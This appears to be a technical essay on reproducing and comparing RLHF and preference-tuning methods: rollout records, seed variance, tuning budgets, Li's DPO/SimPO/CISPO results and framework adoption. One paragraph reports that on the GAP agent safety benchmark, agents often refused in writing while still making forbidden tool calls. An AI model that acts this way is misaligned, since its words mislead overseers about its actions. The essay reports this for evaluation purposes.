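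Lambert added a library of code examples to his textbook in January 2026. On the front page of the repository, *RLHF Book*, he calls the programs "reference implementations" and sends readers to a separate file for setup and usage, but he doesn't give commits, seeds or tuning histories for any runs there. A reading group working through the book describes its public runs in *CLAUDE.md*, a file of instructions for a coding assistant. The group recommends comparing your own curves with them to see whether yours "look reasonable", and in its own replications it aims to match trends, not exact numbers. This comparison is sensible for a student who wants to know why the reward isn't rising. To judge a difference of one or two points, the student would need to know the spread between seeds and have evidence that someone had tuned the settings.

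### Keeping the rollouts

A curve reduces all the rollouts in a step to one number, so nobody can use it to check how the program graded them. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the rollouts themselves in a standard package, the rollout card. It contains:

- the task and the environment in which the model worked
- every model output, tool call and tool result
- files that the model produced, with timing and any failures
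- the rule that turned the rollouts into each reported score, with its version
- a list of the rollouts and fields that the rule ignored

If privacy or licensing prevents a full release, the card lists what is missing. Masters and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring stored outputs from public benchmarks under different rules, without rerunning the models.

| Benchmark | Stored material | Choice in scoring | Change (points) |
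|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Model outputs | Program that runs the tests | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science) | Model outputs | Method of extracting answers | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Patches from two agents | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Final answers | Fixed rules or a model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Tool calls | Final database state or the calls themselves | 16.9 |
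| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Contest entries | Beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 |

SWE-agent and Agentless used the same GPT-4o model on SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-agent failed to submit a patch for 50 of the 500 problems, compared with 4 for Agentless. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they don't. On τ-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher depends on the grader. The largest change is on MLE-Bench, where the pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% when passing requires a gold medal instead of a score above the median. This is also the least surprising change, since a gold medal is much harder to win.

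Others can also use stored rollouts to answer questions that the original researchers didn't ask. In GAP, a safety benchmark for agents with tools, 4,855 written responses counted as safe. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls in the same records and found forbidden ones in 1,002 cases (20.6%). In nearly all of these, the agent had refused the request in writing.

These examples come from tests of finished models, but tuning researchers could use stored rollouts in a similar way. If a grader sometimes timed out and gave correct answers a reward of zero, someone could regrade the rollouts and count the errors. Finding out how much the errors mattered would require a new run, though, because regrading can't undo their effect on the model's weights. Storage is manageable for small experiments. A run of 200 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step and 2,000 tokens per rollout, generates about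 410 million tokens, or roughly 1.6 gigabytes of text.

### When matching curves mislead

Two programs can have matching curves because they share a bug. Hugging Face suspects one in OpenAI's 2019 code, which generates text with a different seed in each of its eight processes but shuffles the data with the same seed in all of them. A faithful copy would repeat the suspected bug and match the original, while a corrected version might not. Comparing PPO implementations with one another can also miss a shared error, since all five public repositories that Liu and colleagues checked divided the loss by response length. Curve matching only tests whether new code behaves like the old code, so both still need to be checked against the method's formula.

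Curves can also differ because the programs compute the reward differently. The 2019 code replaces the score with −1 if a response has no period between tokens 16 and 24. If 20% of responses have no such period and the rest average 2.0, the logged average is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. A program without this rule could log about 2.0 for the same responses.

The penalty for drift causes a similar problem. In vwxyzjn's repository, a descriptive sample from OpenAI's program has a score of 3.29, a divergence of 11.87 and a total reward of 1.51, which implies a β of 0.15. A sample from the new program has a score of 4.89, a divergence of 10.19 and a total reward of 1.09, which implies a β of 0.37. The new sample has a higher score and lower divergence, but its total is lower because its β is more than twice as large. A log should therefore record score, divergence and β separately. The samples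 may come from different points in training, so the difference in totals doesn't contradict the match between the programs.

Even reward models trained with the same recipe can have different scales. Their loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the loss. Across the four seeds of the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for summaries, the average reward had an SD of 2.4 points, while accuracy had an SD of 0.3 percentage points. Hugging Face shifts each model's rewards so that the human-written summaries average zero, which gives the models a common zero point but doesn't equalize the spread of their rewards. To compare two PPO runs that used different reward models, researchers should score both sets of responses with one reward model that neither run used.

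Hosted logs may disappear if the account owner deletes them or the service closes. Some of the source texts for OpenAI's 2019 experiments were missing or corrupted after four years, and a log on someone else's server is no safer. A copy of the log is easy to keep next to the code, because 20 measurements at each of 1,000 steps make only 20,000 numbers, which fit in a small file.

### A band from several seeds

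With a single reference curve, nobody can tell whether a new run is unusually far from it, because the curve contains no information about normal variation. Several seeds make it possible to calculate a band that should contain 95% of new runs from the same recipe:

band = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reference runs, m is their mean at a chosen step, and s is their SD. The value t comes from the t-distribution and is larger for small n. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new run's variation and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean. This band is wider than a confidence interval for the mean, which describes the average of many runs. Using that interval to check individual runs would wrongly reject many normal ones.

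| Reference seeds | Width of the band on each side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 SDs |
| 3 | 5.0 SDs |
| 5 | 3.0 SDs |
| 10 | 2.4 SDs |

Suppose a group publishes five runs of a recipe, and someone else runs the same recipe in another framework. The table shows made-up results at step 200.

| | Reference runs | Mean | SD | Band | New run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (%) | 60.5, 61.0, 61.5, 62.0, 62.5 | 61.5 | 0.79 | 59.1–63.9 | 60.2 |
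| Divergence | 5.6, 5.8, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 5.1–6.9 | 9.4 |

The new run's accuracy is inside the band, but its divergence is far outside it. The researcher should first check that both programs calculate divergence the same way, since some programs sum it over a response's tokens and others average it. If the calculations match, the next things to check are β, the learning rate and the optimizer. Feeding one recorded batch to both programs, as Hugging Face did, would show whether they already differ after the first update.

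A result inside the band is weak evidence that the new program is equivalent. The accuracy band is 4.8 points wide, so a program that is really two points worse would still pass more than half the time. Ruling out a difference of that size requires running the new program several times and comparing its mean accuracy with the reference mean.

Checking many curves also produces false alarms. Checking eight curves at three steps each makes 24 checks. If these were independent, a normal run would fail at least one 71% of the time. Related curves tend to move together, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%. A researcher can instead choose two curves and three steps in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction for six checks. With five reference seeds, this widens the band from 3.0 to 5.3 SDs on each side. The divergence in the example is more than 11 SDs from the mean, so it would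 still fail.

A common shortcut is to check whether a new curve stays between the highest and lowest reference curves. At any one step, a normal run will fall outside the range of ten reference runs with probability 2/11, or 18%, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. Lowering this to 5% takes 39 reference runs. But the check works even if the distribution isn't bell-shaped. Because some seeds may collapse, as two of the small summarization runs did, the published log should include every seed's curve.

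## Do methods still differ when code, data and tuning effort are equal?

When one team trains every method in the same framework, on the same data and from the same starting model, differences in score can't come from the code or data, but they can still come from the settings. Several large comparisons use the same code and data for every method, but they divide the tuning effort differently and disagree about which methods are best.

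### Eight methods at four sizes

Li's 2026 study, the source of the earlier example in which three seeds produced one run, covers about 240 runs in the OXRL framework and cost roughly $705. The runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and used training data from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every run used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch size of eight.

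Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. Besides DPO and KTO, which learns from unpaired responses, these included:

- IPO, which uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses
- SimPO, which drops the frozen starting model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses

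Li also ran GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works on whole responses instead of tokens. The eighth method, CISPO, failed at both sizes where Li tried it. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with a dash where Li reports no score.

| Method | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | 7B, flexible grading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 | – |
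| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| GRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | – | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.86 | 39.58 | – | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points. Each score is an average over three seeds, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.5 points, so the lead is reliable for these settings. GRPO had no such lead at 0.5 billion parameters, and nobody ran it at the larger sizes.

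In Li's best-known finding, SimPO was the worst preference method at the three smaller model sizes but the best method at 7 billion parameters, while SFT went from the best offline method (one that generates no responses during training) to the worst. Li attributes these reversals to model size and advises practitioners not to rely on rankings from small models.

### How the grader affects the reversal

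The main scores come from a strict grader, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Li also graded the responses with a flexible grader, which looks for the final number wherever it appears. Under flexible grading, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, and SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. Li acknowledges that formatting causes much of the reversal, but attributes it to model size in the abstract.

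The flexible grader is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. SimPO scores 4.9 points lower with it than with the other grader, probably because the flexible grader sometimes extracts a wrong number from a response that also contains the correct answer in the required format. SFT ranks last under both graders, so its fall in the ranking is better supported than SimPO's rise.

The 3-billion-parameter results depend even more on grading. The same SFT run raised the model's score from 10.7% to about 18% with the strict grader, but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% with the flexible one, a loss of about 19 points. DPO and SimPO also lowered the flexible score, by 20 and 22 points.

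Li also trained the largest models differently, using LoRA instead of the full fine-tuning used for the rest. To test the effect, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference. But for SFT and SimPO, the LoRA model got exactly as many questions right as the original fully fine-tuned model (18.04% and 6.90%). Two exact ties would be rare with different kinds of training, so someone should check the saved models before relying on this result. Li also did no full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters.

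The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning, and Li kept it at 1e-6. SFT changed the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.6 points, which could mean that SFT doesn't help a strong model or that the learning rate was too low.

Finally, Li reports no 7-billion-parameter runs after the seed repair, so each score at that size effectively comes from one run. If DPO and SimPO vary as much there as they did at 1.5 billion, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is larger than SimPO's strict lead over DPO of 2.0 points.

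Li also argues that rankings change with the task, because SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second on the harder MATH benchmark. The five methods tested on MATH scored between 26.50% and 27.04%, a range of 0.54 points. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of one score is 0.63 points, so the order on MATH carries almost no information.

### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained plain DPO and 19 other preference methods with five seeds each. None of the 19 did significantly better than DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0026. The table shows six of the 20 methods.

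| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | SD (points) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

From this, Li concludes that changing the loss has negligible benefits and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. That follows only if the experiment could have detected a useful gain. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations (SDs). But by a standard power calculation, a t-test with five runs per method has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.0 SDs at the 5% level and about 3.4 SDs at the corrected level. With DPO's SD of 2.27, those are gains of 4.6 and 7.8 points.

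A true gain of 0.8 SDs would pass the ordinary 5% test about one time in five, and the corrected test about one time in forty. Detecting it reliably would take 26 runs per method even without the correction. The lack of a significant winner therefore means that probably none of the variants beats DPO by 8 points or more, but gains of two or three points could easily have been missed.

The ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's gain runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, but an interval widened to account for 19 tests runs from about −2 to more than 10, which includes zero. A real gain would still not be surprising, because ORPO adds a supervised term to its loss and SFT was the strongest offline method at this size.

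A second set of runs gives IPO some support. When Li retrained five methods after repairing the seeds, all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, with a mean lead of 3.2 points (p ≈ 0.01). But DPO beat IPO by 2.5 points at 7 billion parameters.

All of these tests also rely on the doubtful spread between seeds mentioned earlier, where 12 of the 20 methods had the same final loss across seeds but different scores. Even if the evaluation had sampled its answers at random, the SD of a score on 1,319 questions would be at most 1.38 points, the value for a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

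Only ORPO and IPO have SDs below 1.38, so at least 10 of the 12 methods with identical losses must have a larger spread than random answers could explain. An SD from five scores is a rough estimate, but ten of them are very unlikely to be this high by chance. Perhaps the losses came from runs before the seed repair and the scores from runs after it. Either way, the p-values in the table are provisional.

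### One value of β, two different strengths

SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion is the only difference in the experiment that passed the corrected test, and the settings may explain a good part of it. For one pair, the SimPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ a(y_c) − a(y_r) ] − γ )

Here a(y) is the average log-probability per token of response y, y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. The margin γ is a target that β(a(y_c) − a(y_r)) should exceed. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, but also states that the variants used their published defaults.

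Using DPO's usual β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO does not treat them equally, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole response, while SimPO averages them. With this β and responses of 100 tokens, DPO multiplies the average gap per token by 10, and SimPO multiplies it by 0.1.

The effect shows in the weight each loss's gradient gives to a pair that the model already separates well. Apart from a constant factor, this weight is σ(−z), where z is the expression inside σ in the loss. The table gives σ(−z) for three gaps between the preferred and rejected responses. DPO measures the gap as a change from the starting model, and SimPO measures it directly.

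| Average gap per token | DPO, β = 0.1, 100 tokens | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | SimPO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

With DPO or the recommended SimPO settings, the push to separate the two responses weakens as the gap between them grows. With Li's SimPO settings it hardly changes, so training keeps widening the gap, and SimPO has no frozen copy of the model to limit this. A pair reaches SimPO's target when the gap equals γ/β. Meng and colleagues' four main setups used ratios between 0.12 and 0.8, while Li's ratio is 5. At a ratio of 0.8, the typical chosen token must become about 2.2 times as likely as the typical rejected one, compared with about 150 times at a ratio of 5.

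Other groups search β values far from Li's. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* lists β values from 2 to 8 for SimPO, and the lowest value in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* is 0.3.

 (*Intrinsic Mutual Information* and *Normalized Rewards* both date from 2026.)

Researchers disagree about how sensitive SimPO is to its hyperparameters. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a gradient analysis to argue that SimPO is highly sensitive to β and hard to tune. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends SimPO for its robustness, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2. Both can be right if small changes near the recommended values matter little but SimPO fails far from them.

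The settings can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO had the highest strict score at 7 billion parameters with the same values. Training SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters with β = 2 and γ = 1 would settle the question. A run takes 14 minutes, so this would cost a few dollars.

### What equal effort can mean

Li gave every method the same learning rate and one set of hyperparameter values, which is the simplest form of equal tuning effort. This favors whichever method suits the shared values. The learning rate may have hurt SFT as well as SimPO, since Meng and colleagues ran SFT at 2e-5, 20 times Li's rate, though with larger batches and different models.

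Equal tuning effort can also mean an equal number of trials, where the developer tries the same number of settings for every method and keeps the best of each. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tried at least six values of β, combined with four learning rates, for each preference method. Many papers give methods unequal numbers of trials, because a method with two settings of its own has more combinations to search than DPO. The table assumes that each group tried every combination it lists. *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead searched β and γ first, then tried four learning rates on the two best results.

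| Study | DPO trials | SimPO trials |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 1 | 1 |
| Meng and colleagues | 12 | 48 |
| *Pre-DPO* | 15 | 20 |
| *Normalized Rewards*, before learning rates | 3 | 15 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | At least 24 | At least 24 |

Extra trials can find better settings, but if the developer picks the winner on the test itself, they also make a high score by chance more likely. Among equally good settings, the best of 48 scores will on average be 0.6 standard deviations higher than the best of 12. If the standard deviation is one point, that is a gain of 0.6 points, far less than the 6.4 points by which SimPO beat DPO in one of Meng and colleagues' setups, so luck from the larger search can't explain the lead.

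A third meaning of equal tuning effort is equal compute, which favors methods that train quickly. At 1.5 billion parameters, one of Li's GRPO runs took about 2.8 processor-hours and one DPO run took 0.33, so the compute used for a single GRPO run would be enough to try eight DPO settings.

Each of these choices can produce a different winner. In the invented example below, methods A, B and C take 1, 0.5 and 6 hours per run. The scores come from separate test questions and enough reruns to remove the effect of chance. Only the search for settings counts toward the budget.

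| Method | Same settings, one trial (%) | Best of 12 trials (%) | Best within 12 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | 61 | 61 (12 trials) |
| B | 57 | 62 | **63** (24 trials) |
| C | 52 | **64** | 58 (2 trials) |

A wins with shared settings because they happen to suit it. C has the most to gain from tuning, but 12 hours allow only two trials. B runs fast enough to try twice as many settings as A in that time. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who will use a method's defaults needs the first column, and someone with a fixed budget needs the last. The middle column comes closest to comparing what the methods can do, provided that 12 trials are enough for each.

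### Comparisons that tuned every method

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, using eight tuned preference methods. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each resulting model with reference summaries. Seven of the methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. SimPO won 458 comparisons and DPO won 456. The model after SFT alone won 35.6%.

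The near-tie is partly due to the task, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences. On harder chat tests, Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger gaps. They attribute the gaps mainly to whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO's does, or scores each one separately, as ASFT's does. This pattern doesn't appear in the summary results, where the top two methods, APO-Zero and NCA, also score responses separately.

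They also prove that as β approaches zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO and several others point in the same direction as DPO's. When β is very small, the weight in the earlier table is nearly the same for every pair, so the shape of the loss no longer affects the direction of the update. The result covers only that direction, and only at very small β, so methods may still differ at the values people use.

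The largest comparison by number of runs is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 runs on a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters. Each algorithm got a search over three settings with about three values each. A larger Gemma model then judged the tuned models against the SFT model on 200 prompts. Some of the win rates were:

| Method | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
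|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true 10-point gap between two methods would appear as about 4 points. Spangher and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across seeds.

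The search was the same size for each method but may not have helped them all equally. Most of the winning configurations had a learning rate of 1e-7, the smallest value in the stated range, so some methods might have done better with a lower one. For PPO, the third setting searched was the sampling temperature, and the search left out the clipping limit and all settings specific to the value function. PPO's 10-point deficit is therefore weak evidence that a carefully tuned PPO would also do worse.

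Two studies from 2024 had already disagreed about PPO, though both had searched few settings. According to Spangher and colleagues, the Tülu team found PPO slightly better than DPO on several benchmarks, while *Back to Basics* found that simpler REINFORCE methods could beat PPO.

### Faster training or a higher final score

One RL method can lead early in training and fall behind later. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) compares GRPO with a variant, GRPOVI, at eight checkpoints, averaging four runs of each method. GRPOVI had a higher reward after the same number of steps, and its steps took about as long as GRPO's. This is good evidence that GRPOVI trains faster, but it doesn't establish that GRPO would have stayed behind in a longer run.

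*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates the two by fitting an S-shaped curve to each recipe's scores:

score = S + (L − S) / (1 + (H/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, S is the starting score and L is the limit the score approaches. H is the compute at which the score is halfway from S to L, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two methods start at 20% and have B = 1. Method X has a limit of 70% and takes 1,000 hours to get halfway from 20% to its limit. Method Y has a limit of 62% and takes only 300 hours to get halfway. After 500 hours, Y leads by 46% to 37%. After 5,000 hours, X leads by 62% to 60%. The curves cross at 3,375 hours, so the method with the lower limit will look better in any comparison that ends before then.

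Experiments totaling more than 400,000 processor-hours showed that recipes differ in the limit their performance approaches. But how the loss was averaged, how advantages were normalized and which off-policy algorithm was used mostly changed how fast a run approached its limit. Many of the differences between named GRPO variants are of this kind.

Several studies find that the starting model also affects how methods compare. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on problems about wireless signals. GSPO and another variant, GMPO, improved more steadily than GRPO when training began from the base model, but the gap narrowed when it began from a supervised checkpoint. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested common additions to RL one at a time in a single framework. It found that averaging the loss over tokens helped base models more than instruction-tuned ones, and that a plain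 PPO loss with two additions could beat GRPO and DAPO.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that variants designed for more exploration beat GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters but lost their advantage at 3 and 7 billion. The reward also changed at 7 billion, so only the comparison between the two smaller sizes isolates the effect of model size. All the methods ran with default settings, and the GRPO defaults may suit larger models better.

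### Which differences recur

The table shows the gaps, in points, between DPO and four other preference methods. The rows for Meng and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for response length. The rows for Spangher and colleagues use the win rates above.

| Study and test | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral base model | −3.3 | −2.0 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
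| Meng and colleagues, Mistral instruction-tuned | −6.5 | −2.3 | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, summaries | +0.2 | – | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | 0 | −12 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpfulness | −18 | −10 | – | – |
| Li, 1.5B, five seeds | +2.6 | +0.7 | −11.5 | +4.1 |
| Li, 7B, strict grading | −2.5 | −3.6 | +2.0 | – |
| Li, 7B, flexible grading | −1.9 | −2.5 | −4.0 | – |

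KTO trails DPO in every row except Li's 1.5-billion-parameter test, where its lead of 0.7 points is well within the noise. This is the most consistent difference among the four, and it makes sense because KTO doesn't use information about how responses are paired. KTO is still useful for unpaired data.

SimPO's rank against DPO varies between comparisons. It beat DPO clearly when its own developers tuned it, tied when another group gave both methods a wide search, and lost badly with a β far below the recommended range. IPO ranges from slightly ahead of DPO to far behind it, depending on the task. ORPO did best on school mathematics. Meng and colleagues also found that it kept its GSM8K score when scores fell with most other preference methods, which they attribute to its supervised term. On chat, the same term can hurt. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 by training with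 ORPO's preference term alone after SFT, and 13.4% when they kept the supervised term.

GRPO did well in both studies that compared it with preference methods. Its lead over DPO was 8.9 points in Li's test at 1.5 billion parameters, but ranged from −1 to 6 points in the test by Spangher and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues used a version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, while Li's used fixed pairs. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from training on fresh responses, which DPO can also do.

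## When does an implemented method count as validated, and how should its tuning be reported?

Few methods have been compared with others using the same code and data and equal tuning effort. Most users first encounter a new method as an option in a framework, and they may assume it works because it is included.

### What inclusion in a framework shows

In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced the commit histories of seven open-source frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, and compared them with 6,939 papers from January 2025 to June 2026. Of these papers, 1,598 proposed a general RL training method, meaning one for language models broadly rather than for a single task. Only 37 of those methods (2.3%) reached at least one framework, and seven are now in three or more.

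Inclusion can mean very different things, so Pan sorts it into tiers.

| Tier | What it means for a user |
|---|---|
| Default | The method is on unless the user turns it off |
| Conditional default | It comes on when the user enables a related feature |
| Core option | The user can select it as an algorithm in the main code |
| Switch | It modifies the main algorithm |
| Experimental code | It sits outside the main code and may disappear |
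| Recipe | It exists as an example to copy |

Only one of the 37 is an unconditional default. Removal is rare, though TRL has dropped three experimental trainers.

Frameworks usually add a method too early for the decision to rest on independent replication. TRL added GSPO three days after the paper first appeared, and four more frameworks had it within a week. Among recent methods that a framework included, the median time from paper to inclusion was 30 days. That is enough time to write and review code, but rarely enough for another group to tune a baseline and run both methods over many seeds.

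The review records suggest that maintainers mostly check other things. Contributors propose changes through pull requests, which maintainers can discuss and then merge into the main code. Pan coded 88 merged pull requests and 28 pull requests for methods that no framework included.

| Recorded in the discussion | Merged (of 88) | Not merged (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about design or interface | 50 | 7 |
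| Concern about tests or documentation | 39 | 4 |
| Concern about evidence | 18 | 3 |
| Reviewer asked for training results | 17 | 3 |
| Proposer showed training results | 26 | 9 |

About 30% of merged proposals showed training results, as did 32% of unmerged ones. Reviewers asked for results in 8 of 13 merged pull requests in NeMo-RL, Nvidia's framework, but in only 9 of 75 in the other frameworks.

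Inclusion is therefore good evidence that usable code exists, but it doesn't prove that the method performs well. It may provide some indirect evidence of performance. Among the 2025 papers that Pan examined closely, 41% of those with an included method had trained a model of at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the rest. But a large experiment can still have a weak baseline, and companies with large models may also find it easier to get attention.

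Absence from the frameworks is even weaker evidence against a method, because maintainers declined or redirected only 12 of the 1,561 methods left out. For 1,500 of the 1,561, Pan found no issue, pull request or discussion that cited the method's paper.

Users also cannot rely on complaints to expose a bad method. Only 48 of 7,075 public threads reported a training failure, and 23 of those described a collapse without naming a cause.

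### CISPO, in six frameworks and at 0.15%

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) shows how much a method's inclusion and its test result can differ. The method comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large model by the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax found that clipping in PPO and GRPO stopped some low-probability tokens from contributing to the gradient after the first update on a batch.

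CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the token. For each token, the code maximizes

w × A × log π, with w = clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

where π is the token's current probability, ρ is the ratio of that to its probability at generation, and A is the advantage. The code treats w as a constant when it computes the gradient, an operation known as a stop-gradient. As Lambert points out, every token still gets a gradient, and w only bounds how much the ratio can strengthen or weaken it.

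Li trained two models with CISPO in the OXRL framework. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 19.56% before training to 0.15%, or 2 of 1,319 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 31.16% to 5.23% by the end of the first of three passes through the data. Li reports that clipping affected 73–85% of the updates and that the divergence from the starting model was NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation.

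Yet all seven frameworks in Pan's study except OpenRLHF include CISPO. MiniMax used it again for its M2 models. The large 2025 scaling study that fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs also used it, and TRL added CISPO in a commit named after that study. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the scaling study found that CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent methods. That finding is hard to square with the study's broader conclusion that the choice of off-policy algorithm mostly affects speed, but it is still good evidence that CISPO can train a model successfully.

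The implementations may differ enough to explain the contrast. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the lower limit on w is zero, while Li set the limits to 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes on a token, as a multiple of the size of the token's advantage. It uses an upper limit of 1.2 throughout to isolate the effect of the lower limit.

| Ratio ρ | Advantage | GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | CISPO, limits 0 and 1.2 | CISPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 |
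|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | +1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the probability of a token in a wrong response has already fallen to a tenth of what it was, GRPO doesn't push it down further, and CISPO with a lower limit of zero does so only weakly. With Li's limits, the push is eight times as strong as CISPO's and doesn't weaken as the probability falls further. That could destabilize a run in which many tokens are far outside those limits.

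However, a lower limit above zero isn't necessarily a mistake, because *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* and *CorrGRPO* (2026) both define CISPO with two adjustable limits. The limits also don't explain why so many ratios were outside them, even though Li's learning rate of 1e-6 is low. By comparison, clipping affected at most 2% of tokens in Hugging Face's test of two versions of Adam.

One possible cause is that the code computed the ratio over whole responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, the response becomes 1.002¹⁰⁰ = 1.22 times as likely, which is outside Li's range. Li calls CISPO a "sentence-level" method with per-token clipping, whereas MiniMax's weight applies to single tokens. Alternatively, the code may have compared probabilities computed from different text or at different temperatures.

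The NaN divergence is a separate problem. Li set the coefficient of the drift penalty to zero, so the divergence shouldn't affect training. But zero times NaN is NaN, so code that calculates the penalty and multiplies it by zero can pass the NaN to the loss. The models still solved a few problems, so their weights probably weren't all invalid, but these runs can't support conclusions about CISPO until someone finds the cause.

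### What a failed run can show

A failed run shows only that one implementation failed with one set of settings. Li concludes from the poor scores of CISPO and GSPO that the choice between token-level and sentence-level credit has a large effect. That conclusion needs evidence that both losses were implemented correctly and reasonably tuned.

A rough calculation with invented rates shows why bugs deserve attention first. Suppose one in five new implementations has a serious bug, buggy code fails nine times in ten, and correct code with untuned settings fails one time in ten. Out of 100 implementations, 18 would fail because of a bug and 8 would fail without one, so bugs would account for 18 of 26 failures, or 69%. An invalid value in the log would make a bug even more likely.

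Other groups' success is more informative than Li's failure, because a method that trains several large models can't be unworkable in general. But if small models kept collapsing after someone fixed the NaN, checked the loss and tried several clipping ranges, that would be evidence that CISPO is fragile at small sizes. Repeating Li's smaller run with the lower clipping limit set to zero would be a cheap start, since a GRPO run at that size took 6.1 processor-hours, about $18 at Li's prices.

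### Showing that the pipeline can produce a gain

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the experiment is working. Medical laboratories run a sample known to contain a virus alongside the patients' samples, because a negative result means little if the test can't detect the virus. RL experiments that find no gain need the same kind of check.

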